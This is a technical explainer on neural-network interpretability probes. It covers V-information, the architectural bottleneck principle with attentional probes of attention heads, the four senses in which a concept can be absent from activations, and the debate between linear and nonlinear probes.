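# Matching a probe's expressive power to a model's later layers, and what its failure then shows

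## What a probe measures and four things absence can mean

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry a particular concept, such as a word's part of speech, the colour of a disc on a game board or the truth of a sentence. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers to successive layers of several image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers measuring the temperature at many places at once. Many later studies adopted their design.

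When a probe succeeds on new examples, the activations carry the concept in some form. Failure is harder to interpret, because the concept may be missing or the probe may be the wrong kind to detect it. One proposal is to give the probe exactly the same form as the parts of the model that take the same activations as input, so that its failure would mean the model could not use the concept either. Whether this works depends on which of at least four things "absent" means.

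### Activations and probes

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token $t$ a vector, $x_t^0$. Each layer then adds something to every vector. In notation close to that of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, layer $l$ does this in two steps:

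$$x_t^{l,\text{mid}} = x_t^l + \sum_h \mathrm{Att}_l^h(x^l)_t, \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x_t^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Each attention head $\mathrm{Att}_l^h$ moves information between tokens by taking a weighted average of linear projections of the vectors at other positions. The MLP block works on one position at a time and consists of linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After the last layer, an output map (the unembedding) turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, has 8 layers of 8 heads each, and its vectors are 512 numbers long. Large language models have the same structure, with more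 layers, more heads and longer vectors.

The vectors $x_t^l$ are the activations. To probe them, an experimenter picks a layer, runs the model over labelled examples, saves each activation vector $h$ with its label $y$, and fits a classifier to the pairs. The linear version is

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

and training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log f(h)(y)$: a probe pays little where it gave the correct label a high probability and a lot where it gave a low one. The experimenter then measures the probe on examples that training did not touch. For a linear probe this is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum.

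Training a probe on labelled data selects one classifier from a set that the experimenter fixed beforehand, such as all linear classifiers or all MLPs of a given size. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt calls this set the probe family and treats it as a hypothesis about how the activations encode the concept.

### V-information

The classical measure of what one variable reveals about another is Shannon's mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, the drop in uncertainty about $Y$ when an observer learns $X$. It presupposes an observer who can carry out any computation at all. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that observer with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors. Each $f$ in $\mathcal{V}$ returns a probability distribution over labels, either from an input $x$ or from no input, written $\varnothing$.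 The V-entropies are the lowest expected losses that the family can approach with and without the input:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big]$$

V-information is the difference, in bits:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

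The definition has one technical requirement, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a predictor in the family can output a distribution for some input, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs that distribution for every input. Linear probes meet this requirement because their weights can be set to zero. The requirement guarantees that V-information is never negative, and that it is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

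Probing estimates this quantity by subtracting the probe's loss on held-out examples from the loss of guessing by label frequencies. The estimate is too low to the extent that training misses the best probe in the family. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) reports such estimates for models that take speech as input. Linear probes on late-layer activations recovered 1.49 to 1.75 of the 2 available bits about a speaker's emotion in cases where the signal was strong. They recovered only 0.23 to 0.41 of 1 bit about whether an utterance was a question or a statement, although the model's own output map ranked questions above statements well (an AUC of 0.81 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance). Activations can therefore put examples roughly in the right order even when a linear probe recovers less than half the information about their labels.

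If $\mathcal{V}$ is a subset of $\mathcal{U}$, the infimum for $\mathcal{U}$ runs over more candidates, so $H_{\mathcal{U}}(Y \mid X) \le H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$. The larger family never has the higher loss, but it can still extract less V-information if its loss without the input, $H_{\mathcal{U}}(Y)$, is lower than $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$. For example, suppose the input fully determines a balanced yes/no label, and the predictors in a small family can output only 90/10 or 10/90. The family's expected loss is 1.74 bits without the input and 0.15 bits with it, so its V-information is 1.59 bits about a one-bit label. Adding a predictor that always outputs 50/50 lowers the loss without the input to 1 bit, and the V-information to 0.85 bits. Ordinary probes have a bias term $b$ that can match any label frequencies, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ equals the Shannon entropy $H(Y)$ for all of them, and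 enlarging a family of such probes never reduces the V-information it extracts.

Mutual information is the end of that road. Let $\Omega$ be the family of all predictors whatever. The expected loss of any $f$ splits into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big] = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,f[x])\big]$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the prediction lies from the true distribution of labels given $x$. It is never negative and vanishes when the two agree. Since $\Omega$ contains the true distribution, $H_\Omega(Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X)$ and $I_\Omega(X \to Y) = I(X;Y)$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, add that a family need not be anywhere near this large: one that contains the true conditional distribution already reaches the ceiling.

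### Why computation can raise V-information

Mutual information obeys the data processing inequality. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

so no processing of $X$ can add information about $Y$. Each layer of a network is a function of the one before, and therefore the activations of a later layer, taken together, never hold more about a label than those of an earlier one. ("Taken together" matters in a transformer. The vector at a single token can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from other tokens.)

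The inequality concerns an unrestricted reader, which loses nothing by starting from $X$ because it can apply $t$ itself. If $f$ is in $\Omega$, so is "first $t$, then $f$". A restricted family usually lacks this property. A linear probe after a nonlinear layer benefits from computation that no linear probe before the layer could do, so $I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y)$ can exceed $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$. Linear probes can therefore improve with depth without contradicting the inequality. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

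Xu and colleagues use the example of encryption. With a known public key, a message and its encrypted form determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with any label, but a text classifier can extract almost nothing from the encrypted form. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* and test it. They trained transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that update by a fixed local rule. The models' loss reached the Shannon entropy, the lowest possible loss, when they predicted the row eight steps ahead, but stayed above it when they predicted the starting row from the later one.

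### An equality that a linear probe cannot see

A small example shows the difference. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the activations store them along two perpendicular directions, $h = a\,u + b\,v$. The concept is whether $a$ equals $b$. They are equal half the time, so the label has one bit of entropy. Since $h$ determines both $a$ and $b$, the mutual information between $h$ and the label is also one bit.

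A linear probe gives each case a score $s = \alpha a + \beta b + c$, where a positive score favours "equal".

| $a$ | $b$ | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | equal | $\alpha + \beta + c$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | equal | $-\alpha - \beta + c$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | different | $\alpha - \beta + c$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | different | $-\alpha + \beta + c$ |

The two "equal" scores add up to $2c$, and so do the two "different" ones, whatever the weights. The margin $m$ by which the probe favours the correct label is $s$ in the equal cases and $-s$ in the others, so the four margins sum to zero. The loss in each case is $\log_2(1 + e^{-m})$, a convex function, so the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin, which is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Zero weights achieve this minimum. The best linear probe therefore does exactly as well as one that ignores the activations, and its V-information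 is 0 bits.

However, a linear rule that answers "equal" only when both values are $+1$ reaches 75% accuracy, because it is right in three of the four cases. Training on cross-entropy will not find that rule, but 75% accuracy on a problem like this is not evidence that a linear probe can read the concept.

Now give the probe two ReLU units:

$$|a+b| = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)$$

The quantity $|a+b|$ is 2 when the values agree and 0 when they differ. The score $k(|a+b| - 1)$ therefore has margin $k$ in all four cases, and as $k$ grows the loss $\log_2(1+e^{-k})$ goes to zero, so the family extracts the full bit. A probe with a product term would also work, since $ab$ is $+1$ exactly when the values agree. Up to a swap of labels, this is the XOR problem, which Minsky and Papert used in 1969 to show the limits of single-layer networks. *Logical Activation Functions* (2021) recounts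 this history and cautions that the ReLU solution joins two of the regions into a stripe, which fits the training points but gives wrong answers beyond them.

Suppose the model's next MLP block computes $|a+b|$ and adds it to the activations. A linear probe then recovers 0 bits before this block and 1 bit after it, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

A probe's result also depends on its training data. If $b$ is $+1$ in every training example, "equal" just means $a = +1$, so a linear probe can succeed by reading $a$ alone. That probe will be wrong whenever $b$ is $-1$.

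Othello-GPT is a similar case. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes never got below 20% error, while MLP probes got down to 1.7%, and the paper concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues then changed the label from black or white to the current player's disc or the opponent's, and linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move, so its color depends on whether two binary facts match. The earlier linear probes had failed on a label that combines whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and the model stored the first of these linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites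 the case in arguing that claims about linear representation are well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

Even among linear probes, expressive power depends on how large the weights can be. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation* (2025), the XOR of two inputs is linearly decodable after one nonlinear layer, but the readout needs coefficients as large as 40/3, compared with 4 for one of the inputs alone. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a linear probe can miss a concept that a linear probe with unrestricted weights would detect.

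### Four senses of absence

Let $H$ be all the activations that the later layers read, where the later layers are everything the model computes from $H$ to its output. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the family of predictors that those layers could implement with some setting of their weights, given a fixed rule for turning the model's output into a label (for example, comparing the scores for "yes" and "no"). "The concept is absent" can then mean any of the following.

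| Sense | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Absent from the activations | $I(H;Y) = 0$: no reader of any kind could do better than guessing |
| Beyond the probe family | $I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to Y) = 0$ for the chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ |
| Beyond the architecture | $I_{\mathcal{L}}(H \to Y) = 0$: no setting of the later layers' weights would extract anything |
| Unread by the trained weights | the later layers as trained, under the same rule, predict the label no better than guessing |

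Three of these are ordered so that each implies the next. A concept absent from the activations is also beyond the architecture, because V-information is zero for every family when the concept and the activations are independent. A concept beyond the architecture is also unread by the trained weights, because those weights are one of the settings that $\mathcal{L}$ covers.

The chain has two conditions. First, $H$ must include every route to the output. If an experimenter probes the vector at only one token, the concept may reach the output from another. Second, the rule for reading the output must stay fixed. If the later layers merely copy $a$ and $b$ into two scores, an unrestricted decoder can compute the equality from those scores even though the model did not. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also shows, with a two-class example, that a wrong answer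 under one rule does not prove that the scores have lost the information.

None of these steps holds in reverse. The equality is present in $h$, but the architecture can't extract it if only a linear output map follows. Trained weights can also fail to extract, or only partly extract, a concept that other weights would extract. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on final-layer activations recovered the correct answer, from about 50 candidates, in 73.9% of the trials the model had answered wrongly. Little follows that layer except the output map, which is also linear, so weights of the right form to extract the answer exist. But the experiment looks only at errors, and the model's overall accuracy was 25.5%, so the result shows a partial failure to read the answer, not a complete one. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) makes this distinction by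 scoring each layer twice, once with a trained linear probe and once with the model's own output map, which adds no new parameters. Neither score is causal evidence. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives the established view that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

The remaining sense, "beyond the probe family", has no fixed place in the chain. Absence from the activations implies it, and the two are equivalent for an unrestricted family. Its relation to the architecture depends on which family contains the other. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains everything in $\mathcal{L}$, a concept beyond the probe family is also beyond the architecture, and therefore unread. If $\mathcal{V}$ is smaller, a concept beyond the architecture is also beyond the probe family, but not the reverse, so a null result doesn't settle what the model can do.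 A very large $\mathcal{V}$ makes null results strong evidence but success weak evidence. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that unboundedly expressive probes give no guarantee that the system can use what they find. Failure and success both carry over to the architecture only when the two families coincide, which is the idea behind mirroring a component.

All of this concerns the best probe in each family, which training may not find. For the equality, however, the best linear probe is known exactly, and it recovers 0 bits. This rules out the model using the equality only if there is nothing but a linear map between those activations and the output. With one MLP block in between, the model could still compute $|a+b|$ at the next step and answer correctly every time.

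## The case for a probe that mirrors the component reading the activations

A probe with the form of the next MLP block would have found the equality that the linear probe missed. In 2022 Pimentel and colleagues made this kind of matching a general rule, the architectural bottleneck principle. Under this principle, a probe used to measure how much information a component could extract from its input activations should look exactly like that component.

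### Why the component sets the limit

Most earlier probing studies asked how much information a set of activations contains. Pimentel and colleagues derive the principle by asking instead how much of that information a particular component of the model could use. A component can use no more than its form allows it to compute, so its form is a bottleneck on what the model can do with the activations. A probe of the same form therefore has the same bottleneck.

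Some older advice on probe design is a special case of matching the probe to the component that reads the activations. The last step of a typical network is a linear map followed by a softmax, so a probe that mirrors it is a linear probe, like Alain and Bengio's. At the other extreme, if the component were expressive enough to decode everything, the matched probe would estimate the mutual information. Between these extremes, the component determines the probe's capacity, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose it.

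Pimentel and colleagues also describe the method as an ablation study in reverse. In an ablation, a researcher removes a component and measures how much worse the model gets. This shows how important the component is but not what it does. In their method, the researcher freezes everything up to the component and measures how well a new component of the same form can learn one chosen task. The new component starts from random weights, so the result is evidence about the form but not yet about the model's actual weights.

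### An attention head as a parser

The researchers tested the principle on syntax. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, except for one word (usually the main verb), which attaches to an artificial root. In "birds sing", "birds" depends on "sing", and "sing" attaches to the root. Attention heads were the natural component to copy because they are the only part of a transformer that has access to more than one token at a time. Several groups had also claimed, though others disagreed, that heads use syntax to compute their attention weights.

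At a given layer, the model has a vector $r_i$ of $d_1$ numbers for each word $i$. An attention head has a key matrix $K$ and a query matrix $Q$, each with $d_2$ rows and $d_1$ columns. It scores every pair of words and turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top (Q r_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}$$

Pimentel and colleagues' attentional probe uses these same two formulas. Its matrices have the same shape as the model's, with $d_2 = 64$ and $d_1 = 768$ in the models they studied, which makes 98,304 trainable numbers. The probe learns its own $K$ and $Q$ and does not use the model's trained ones. It computes only the attention weights. A complete head then uses those weights to average a further projection of the vectors, but the probe omits this step because the question is how much syntax a transformer could use while computing the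 weights.

A head produces weights and a syntax tree is a set of links, so the probe needs a rule for getting from one to the other. The rule gives each tree $\mathbf{a}$ a probability proportional to the product of the weights on its links:

$$q(\mathbf{a} \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in \mathbf{a}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\mathbf{a}'} \prod_{(i,j) \in \mathbf{a}'} w_{ij}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every possible tree for a sentence of that length, and an extra vector $r_0$ stands for the root.

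In the sentence "birds sing", for example, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on word $j$ being the governor of word $i$. Suppose the row for "birds" has 0.6 at "sing" and 0.2 at the root, and the row for "sing" has 0.5 at the root and 0.2 at "birds". (The remainder of each row falls on the word itself, and no tree uses it.) Only two trees are possible, and the product of the weights is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ for the correct one and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ for the one with "birds" at the root. The correct tree gets a probability of $0.30/0.34$, or 88%, so the probe's loss is $-\log_2 0.88$, about 0.18 bits.

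The number of trees in the denominator grows quickly with sentence length. A sentence of $n$ words has $n^{n-1}$ trees with a single word at the root. For 15 words, the average length in the English data, that is about 29 quadrillion trees, and a uniform guess among them would have a log loss of 55 bits. By the matrix-tree theorem from graph theory, the whole sum equals a determinant built from the weights, which a computer can calculate quickly. Training adjusts $K$ and $Q$ to lower the average log loss on the correct tree. The probe family is the set of all distributions over trees that some choice of $K$ and $Q$ can produce.

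Calculating V-information also requires a baseline loss, measured without the activations. Pimentel and colleagues obtained it by training the same formulas on one learned vector per position in the sentence instead of the activations. The resulting parser can learn that the second word often depends on the third, but it has no information about which words they are. The reported bits measure how much the activations reduce the loss compared with positions alone.

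### How much syntax the probe extracted

Pimentel and colleagues probed multilingual BERT in English, Basque, Tamil and Turkish, and two English models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. All three are transformers that learned to fill in masked words. As a control, they also probed a transformer with BERT's architecture and random weights. The correct trees came from the Universal Dependencies treebanks, collections of sentences annotated with their syntax.

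To see how much there was to find, they estimated the mutual information with a bigger parser, which could pass the activations through an MLP before scoring each pair of words. They trained 50 versions with randomly chosen settings and kept the best estimate for each language. The share of the total that the probe family can extract is what they call the V-coefficient:

$$C_{\mathcal{V}} = \frac{I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to A)}{I(R;A)}$$

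where $R$ stands for the activations and $A$ for the tree. In English, the best layer of each model gave the following values.

| Model | Best layer | Extracted by the attentional probe | Estimated total | V-coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 31.2 bits | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 31.2 bits | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 31.2 bits | 89% |

A single attention head the same size as the model's own, with suitable weights, could recover most of a sentence's syntax tree from the middle layers. The other three languages followed the same trend, although the estimated total for Turkish was only about 15 bits, probably because the Turkish sentences were the shortest. Pimentel and colleagues assume that activations keep all the information in the original sentence, so they use the same estimated total for every model in a given language.

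The percentages are rough. A V-coefficient is guaranteed to stay below 100% only if the loss without the activations equals the true entropy, as the example of the family that could answer only 90/10 or 10/90 showed. A parser that sees only positions cannot reproduce the real distribution of trees exactly, so its loss is somewhat too high, and this overstates the activations' contribution by a few bits. The same is true of the bigger parser used to compute the total. Imperfect training has the opposite effect on both numbers.

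The untrained control matters more for the argument. An attentional probe on its activations had the same form and number of trainable weights but did not perform as well. If the probe had simply learned to parse from the word identities in the activations, it should have performed about equally well on the trained and untrained models. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that training shapes a model's activations so that its attention heads could decode syntax from them.

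Hewitt and Manning's 2019 structural probe uses one projection matrix where an attention head uses two. Setting $K = Q$ in the attentional probe gives a slightly smaller family of probes, closely related to the structural probe, and in English the best of these recovered only about 23 bits. The formulas suggest a reason. Each tree takes exactly one weight from each word's row, so the softmax denominators are the same for all trees and cancel out, leaving only the scores $\alpha_{ij}$. When $K = Q$, the score for "birds" depending on "sing" equals the score for "sing" depending on "birds". The scores can then show which words are linked, but only the choice of root determines which way the links point.

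Finally, Pimentel and colleagues put the attention weights from BERT's pretrained heads into the tree formula without any training. They scored the results by the share of words assigned the correct governor. No single head scored close to the trained probe, and none produced weights that strongly resembled syntax trees. The test is narrow because it examines the heads one at a time and through one formula. The syntax might be spread over several heads, a possibility for which they cite some earlier support. The paper also lists eight heads per layer for BERT, but the base version has twelve, so the comparison may have left some out.

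### From an upper bound to an absence claim

Pimentel and colleagues claim only that the amount of information a component could extract is an upper bound on the amount it does extract, and they leave open how tight the bound is. In their experiment the bound was high, at about 28 bits of syntax for BERT's heads, but they found no sign that any one of the frozen heads used that information. They measure the information that is present and do not argue that any concept is missing.

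The absence argument is what the same reasoning yields when the bound comes out near zero. A component that uses no more than it could extract, and could extract nothing, uses nothing. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The probe family contains every function that the component could compute from these activations, under any setting of its weights.
2. The best member of the family extracts no information about the concept.
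3. The trained probe is close to that best member.
4. Therefore the component cannot extract the concept from these activations.

An experiment does not deliver the second premise directly. It delivers one trained probe and that probe's loss on new examples, and the third premise has to carry the finding over to the rest of the family. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of functions that the component can compute, $\hat{I}$ the number of bits that the trained probe extracts, and $\delta$ the training gap, which is the difference between its expected loss and that of the best member. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains $\mathcal{C}$, and both have the same loss without the activations, then

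$$I_{\mathcal{C}}(H \to Y) \;\le\; I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to Y) \;=\; \hat{I} + \delta$$

Suppose a matched probe extracts 0.02 bits about a yes/no label, and the experimenter has good reason to think that $\delta$ is below 0.05. Then the component could extract at most 0.07 bits. Without a bound on $\delta$, the probe's result puts no upper limit on what the component could extract. Pimentel and colleagues list the training gap as a separate source of error and expect it to be small for a probe the size of one head.

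Interpreting a probe's success requires fewer assumptions than interpreting its failure. If a badly trained probe extracts 28 bits, some setting of its weights extracts 28 bits, and a larger training gap would only mean that the true figure is higher. The English result is therefore sound evidence that BERT's heads could extract *at least* about 28 bits (apart from the error in the baseline), but weaker evidence that they could extract *at most* 28. Concluding that they couldn't extract the other 3.2 bits of the estimated total depends on the third premise, just as a conclusion from a complete null result would.

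The symmetric probe shows how easily the first premise fails. Setting $K = Q$, a seemingly minor simplification, loses about 5 bits. A researcher who had only that probe, and took it to be a fair copy of a head, would have wrongly concluded that a head couldn't access those bits. A probe that roughly matches the component can support a claim of presence, provided it can do nothing that the component can't. To support a claim of absence, the probe must be able to do at least everything that the component can.

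The best attentional probe could score below zero on activations with no usable trace of word order, because it has no bias term. If it sets $K$ to zero, all the weights become equal and every tree gets the same probability. This is probably a worse guess than that of the position-only parser, which defines the zero point. Giving the probe the position vectors alongside the activations would fix the problem. The probe family would then be slightly larger than the component's, but that doesn't weaken a claim of absence.

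The conclusion also applies only to the component that the probe copies. A null result from an attentional probe at layer 7 would mean that no single head at layer 7 could base its attention weights on the tree. The MLP block that follows, or several heads working together, might still be able to use the tree.

The premises all certainly hold when the property is whether $a$ equals $b$ and the component reading the activations is a linear output map. In the experiments of Pimentel and colleagues, the untrained transformer comes closest to a case where the probe fails. They assume that activations preserve all the information in the sentence, so the untrained model's activations still contain the syntax in Shannon's sense. But a probe shaped like an attention head could not extract it as well as it did from the trained models.

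### Citations, objections and a rival rule

Later papers have cited the principle for several purposes. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of interpretability research on language models, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) put it among the designs that reflect a model's own processing and name the logit lens as the current example. The logit lens only partly resembles a probe built on this principle, because it applies the model's own trained output map to the activations of earlier layers and trains nothing new. Its closest counterpart in the 2022 experiments is therefore the test of BERT's frozen heads.

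In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) give the principle that a probe should mirror the component reading the activations as one of the arguments for nonlinear probes. The principle does support nonlinear probes when that component is an attention head or MLP block, but it prescribes a linear probe when the component is an output map. They also raise the usual worry that an expressive probe may learn the task by itself. Their extreme example is a language model that learns to write captions from the output of a frozen image encoder. The language model is formally a probe on the encoder, but nobody would credit the encoder with the ability to write captions.

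This objection applies to a probe's successes but not to its null results. Even for successes, the concern is limited when the probe matches a single head, has fewer than 100,000 weights and is compared with an untrained control. It would be serious for a probe that copied all the later layers of a large model, because such a probe would practically be a language model.

Pimentel later co-wrote *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which treats the choice of probe as unsettled. The paper studies causal abstraction, a method that tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher trains a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swaps values through the map, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With sufficiently flexible maps, language models with random weights passed this test perfectly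 on a task of picking the right name to end a sentence. But the maps did poorly when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

Sutter and colleagues see this as the old argument over how complex a probe may be, which they write the probing literature never solved. Their list of attempted solutions includes penalties for complexity and controls for memorisation, but not the architectural bottleneck principle. They cite the principle elsewhere as evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly, though that support is thin because the 2022 experiments had no linear probe for comparison. The principle could not rescue causal abstraction, plausibly because it needs a component to copy. A probe takes the place of such a component, but the map in causal abstraction translates activations back and forth at one spot in the network, which no part of the model does.

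In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) say they know of no general framework for deriving probe families from first principles, and they propose one that copies no component. If two models always give identical outputs and both end in a linear output map, then under mild conditions their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A probe that works on one model should have a counterpart on the other, so the probe family should remain the same set of functions under this change of coordinates. Lee and Kondor also want the family to be a linear space of finite dimension, so that it can't fit arbitrary boundaries. They prove that the only families meeting both demands consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes being the degree-one case.

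The two rules often agree. Both recommend a linear probe before the output map. An attention score is a sum of 64 products, each multiplying one projection of $r_i$ by one projection of $r_j$, so it is a polynomial of degree two and also fits Lee and Kondor's scheme. The rules disagree at the MLP block, because no polynomial equals a ReLU. The MLP fails only the scheme's requirement of a finite-dimensional linear space, since its first weight matrix can absorb the change of coordinates.

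Which rule is better depends on the claim. Lee and Kondor want a probe's success to reflect the activations, not an accident of coordinates or the probe's own power, and a small family of probes helps with that. Their restriction is a problem for a claim that something is absent from the activations entering an MLP block. Polynomials of bounded degree omit functions that the block can compute, so the first premise fails.

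Other papers use probes to reason about whether information is absent, or about how much a model could use, without matching the probe to the later layers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats probing as a simple test of whether a model could exploit some information, and remarks that a probe's error would stay high if the information were absent. That is true, but high error implies absence only if the probe could have read the information in whatever form it took. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls probing an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use. This holds when the probe family is at least as expressive as the later layers, but not for a linear probe in the middle of a network, as the equality showed.

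Anyone looking for applications of the principle should also beware of a similar name. What engineers now call an attention probe is a different device from the attentional probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), each head of an attention probe has one learned query vector $q$ and one learned value vector $v$, and computes

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}\,(v^\top y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}}$$

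where $y_j$ is the activation of token $j$ after it has passed through an MLP. The result is a single score for a whole text. In a transformer's own head the query is computed from a token's activations and changes with them, whereas $q$ is the same for every input. Nothing ties the size of the probe to the size of Gemini's heads either, so a null result from an attention probe would not satisfy the first premise on the strength of its name.

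The principle has not displaced linear probes in syntax research. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the main family of syntax probes as assuming that linguistic structure is linearly readable, and nonlinear probes as a parallel effort. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the field still disagrees about whether to use the smallest adequate probe or the most expressive one available, so it presents its own measurements as relative to the decoder that produced them.

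## The case for simpler probes and the case for unrestricted ones

Most researchers do not choose their probes by the architectural bottleneck principle. Many keep the probe linear, or at least small, so that they can credit its success to the activations. Others argue for the most powerful probe they can train. These choices lead to very different conclusions when a probe fails.

### The case for linear probes

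Because a network's output map is linear, the earlier layers must put the answer into a form that a linear map can decode. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) extends this reasoning to the rest of the network, arguing that training may favour features that lie along a straight direction because they can pass through the network's many affine maps (linear maps plus a shift) with little distortion. Geiger, Harding and Icard note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that neuroscientists rely on a similar rule of thumb: if a linear map can decode some information, a downstream system can probably read it easily.

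A linear probe's success is also easy to credit to the model rather than to the probe. When the concept is whether $a$ equals $b$, a linear probe succeeds only after the model's MLP block has computed this, so its results can be used to locate the computation. An MLP probe succeeds both before and after the block, so its results can't. On this reading, a linear probe's failure is evidence that the model has not yet computed the concept in a simple form, but it is not evidence about whether the next layer will.

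Linear probes have also worked well in practice. They have found single directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and pushing activations along those directions changes the model's behaviour accordingly. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) adds that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active features, do not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

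The theory behind this record is much narrower. Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs that training promotes linear structure apply only to the last layer, just before the output map. In experiments, however, the clearest linear structure tends to appear in the middle layers, and why it does is still an open problem.

### How rare nonlinear codes are

To turn a linear null result into an absence claim, a researcher has to assume that models don't store concepts in a form that linear probes miss. In August 2025 Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that holds a causal variable in a nonlinear code. A causal variable here is a quantity that the model computes and then uses, so that changing it changes the output in a predictable way. The clearest nonlinear code they cite comes from small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of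 symbols. In these networks the direction of a vector stores which symbol it is, and its order of magnitude stores the symbol's position. The other candidates, such as Othello-playing models and the circle on which some language models place the days of the week, are disputed. (A linear classifier can pick out any one of seven points on a circle, because each is a corner of a convex shape.)

The nearest thing to a counterexample since then is in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which studies function vectors. Adding a function vector to a model's activations makes the model perform a task, such as naming an object's colour. The paper tests whether a decoder can recover the answer on 12 tasks in 6 models.

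| Simplest decoder that recovered the answer | Cases out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Logit lens (the model's own output map) | 61 |
| Tuned lens (the output map after a learned affine correction) | 1 |
| MLP probe with two layers | 5 |
| None of these | 5 |

The paper takes the five cases that only the MLP probe could read as evidence of a nonlinear code. But it did not test a linear probe trained on the task's own labels, and such a probe might have succeeded where the output map's fixed weights failed. The statement by Geiger and colleagues therefore still appears to stand. In the five cases that no decoder could read, steering still worked, with success rates between 46% and 90%. Perhaps the vector only determines which task the later layers carry out, and the answer does not yet exist at the layer where the decoders were applied.

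The lack of known examples of nonlinear structure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most searches have used linear tools and nonlinear ones might have found more. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and syntax, all of which rely on the assumption that linear transformations will reveal the relevant structure if it exists. Lee and colleagues make the same complaint about the wider literature.

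Their survey also includes a case where a linear search failed even though the models plainly had the knowledge. Researchers looked for a linear map from a model's activations for a subject to its activations for the related object. In GPT-J and OLMo, two open language models, they found such maps for relations common in the training text, such as a country and its capital. They found none for rarer relations, such as a company and its chief executive, although earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of fact well.

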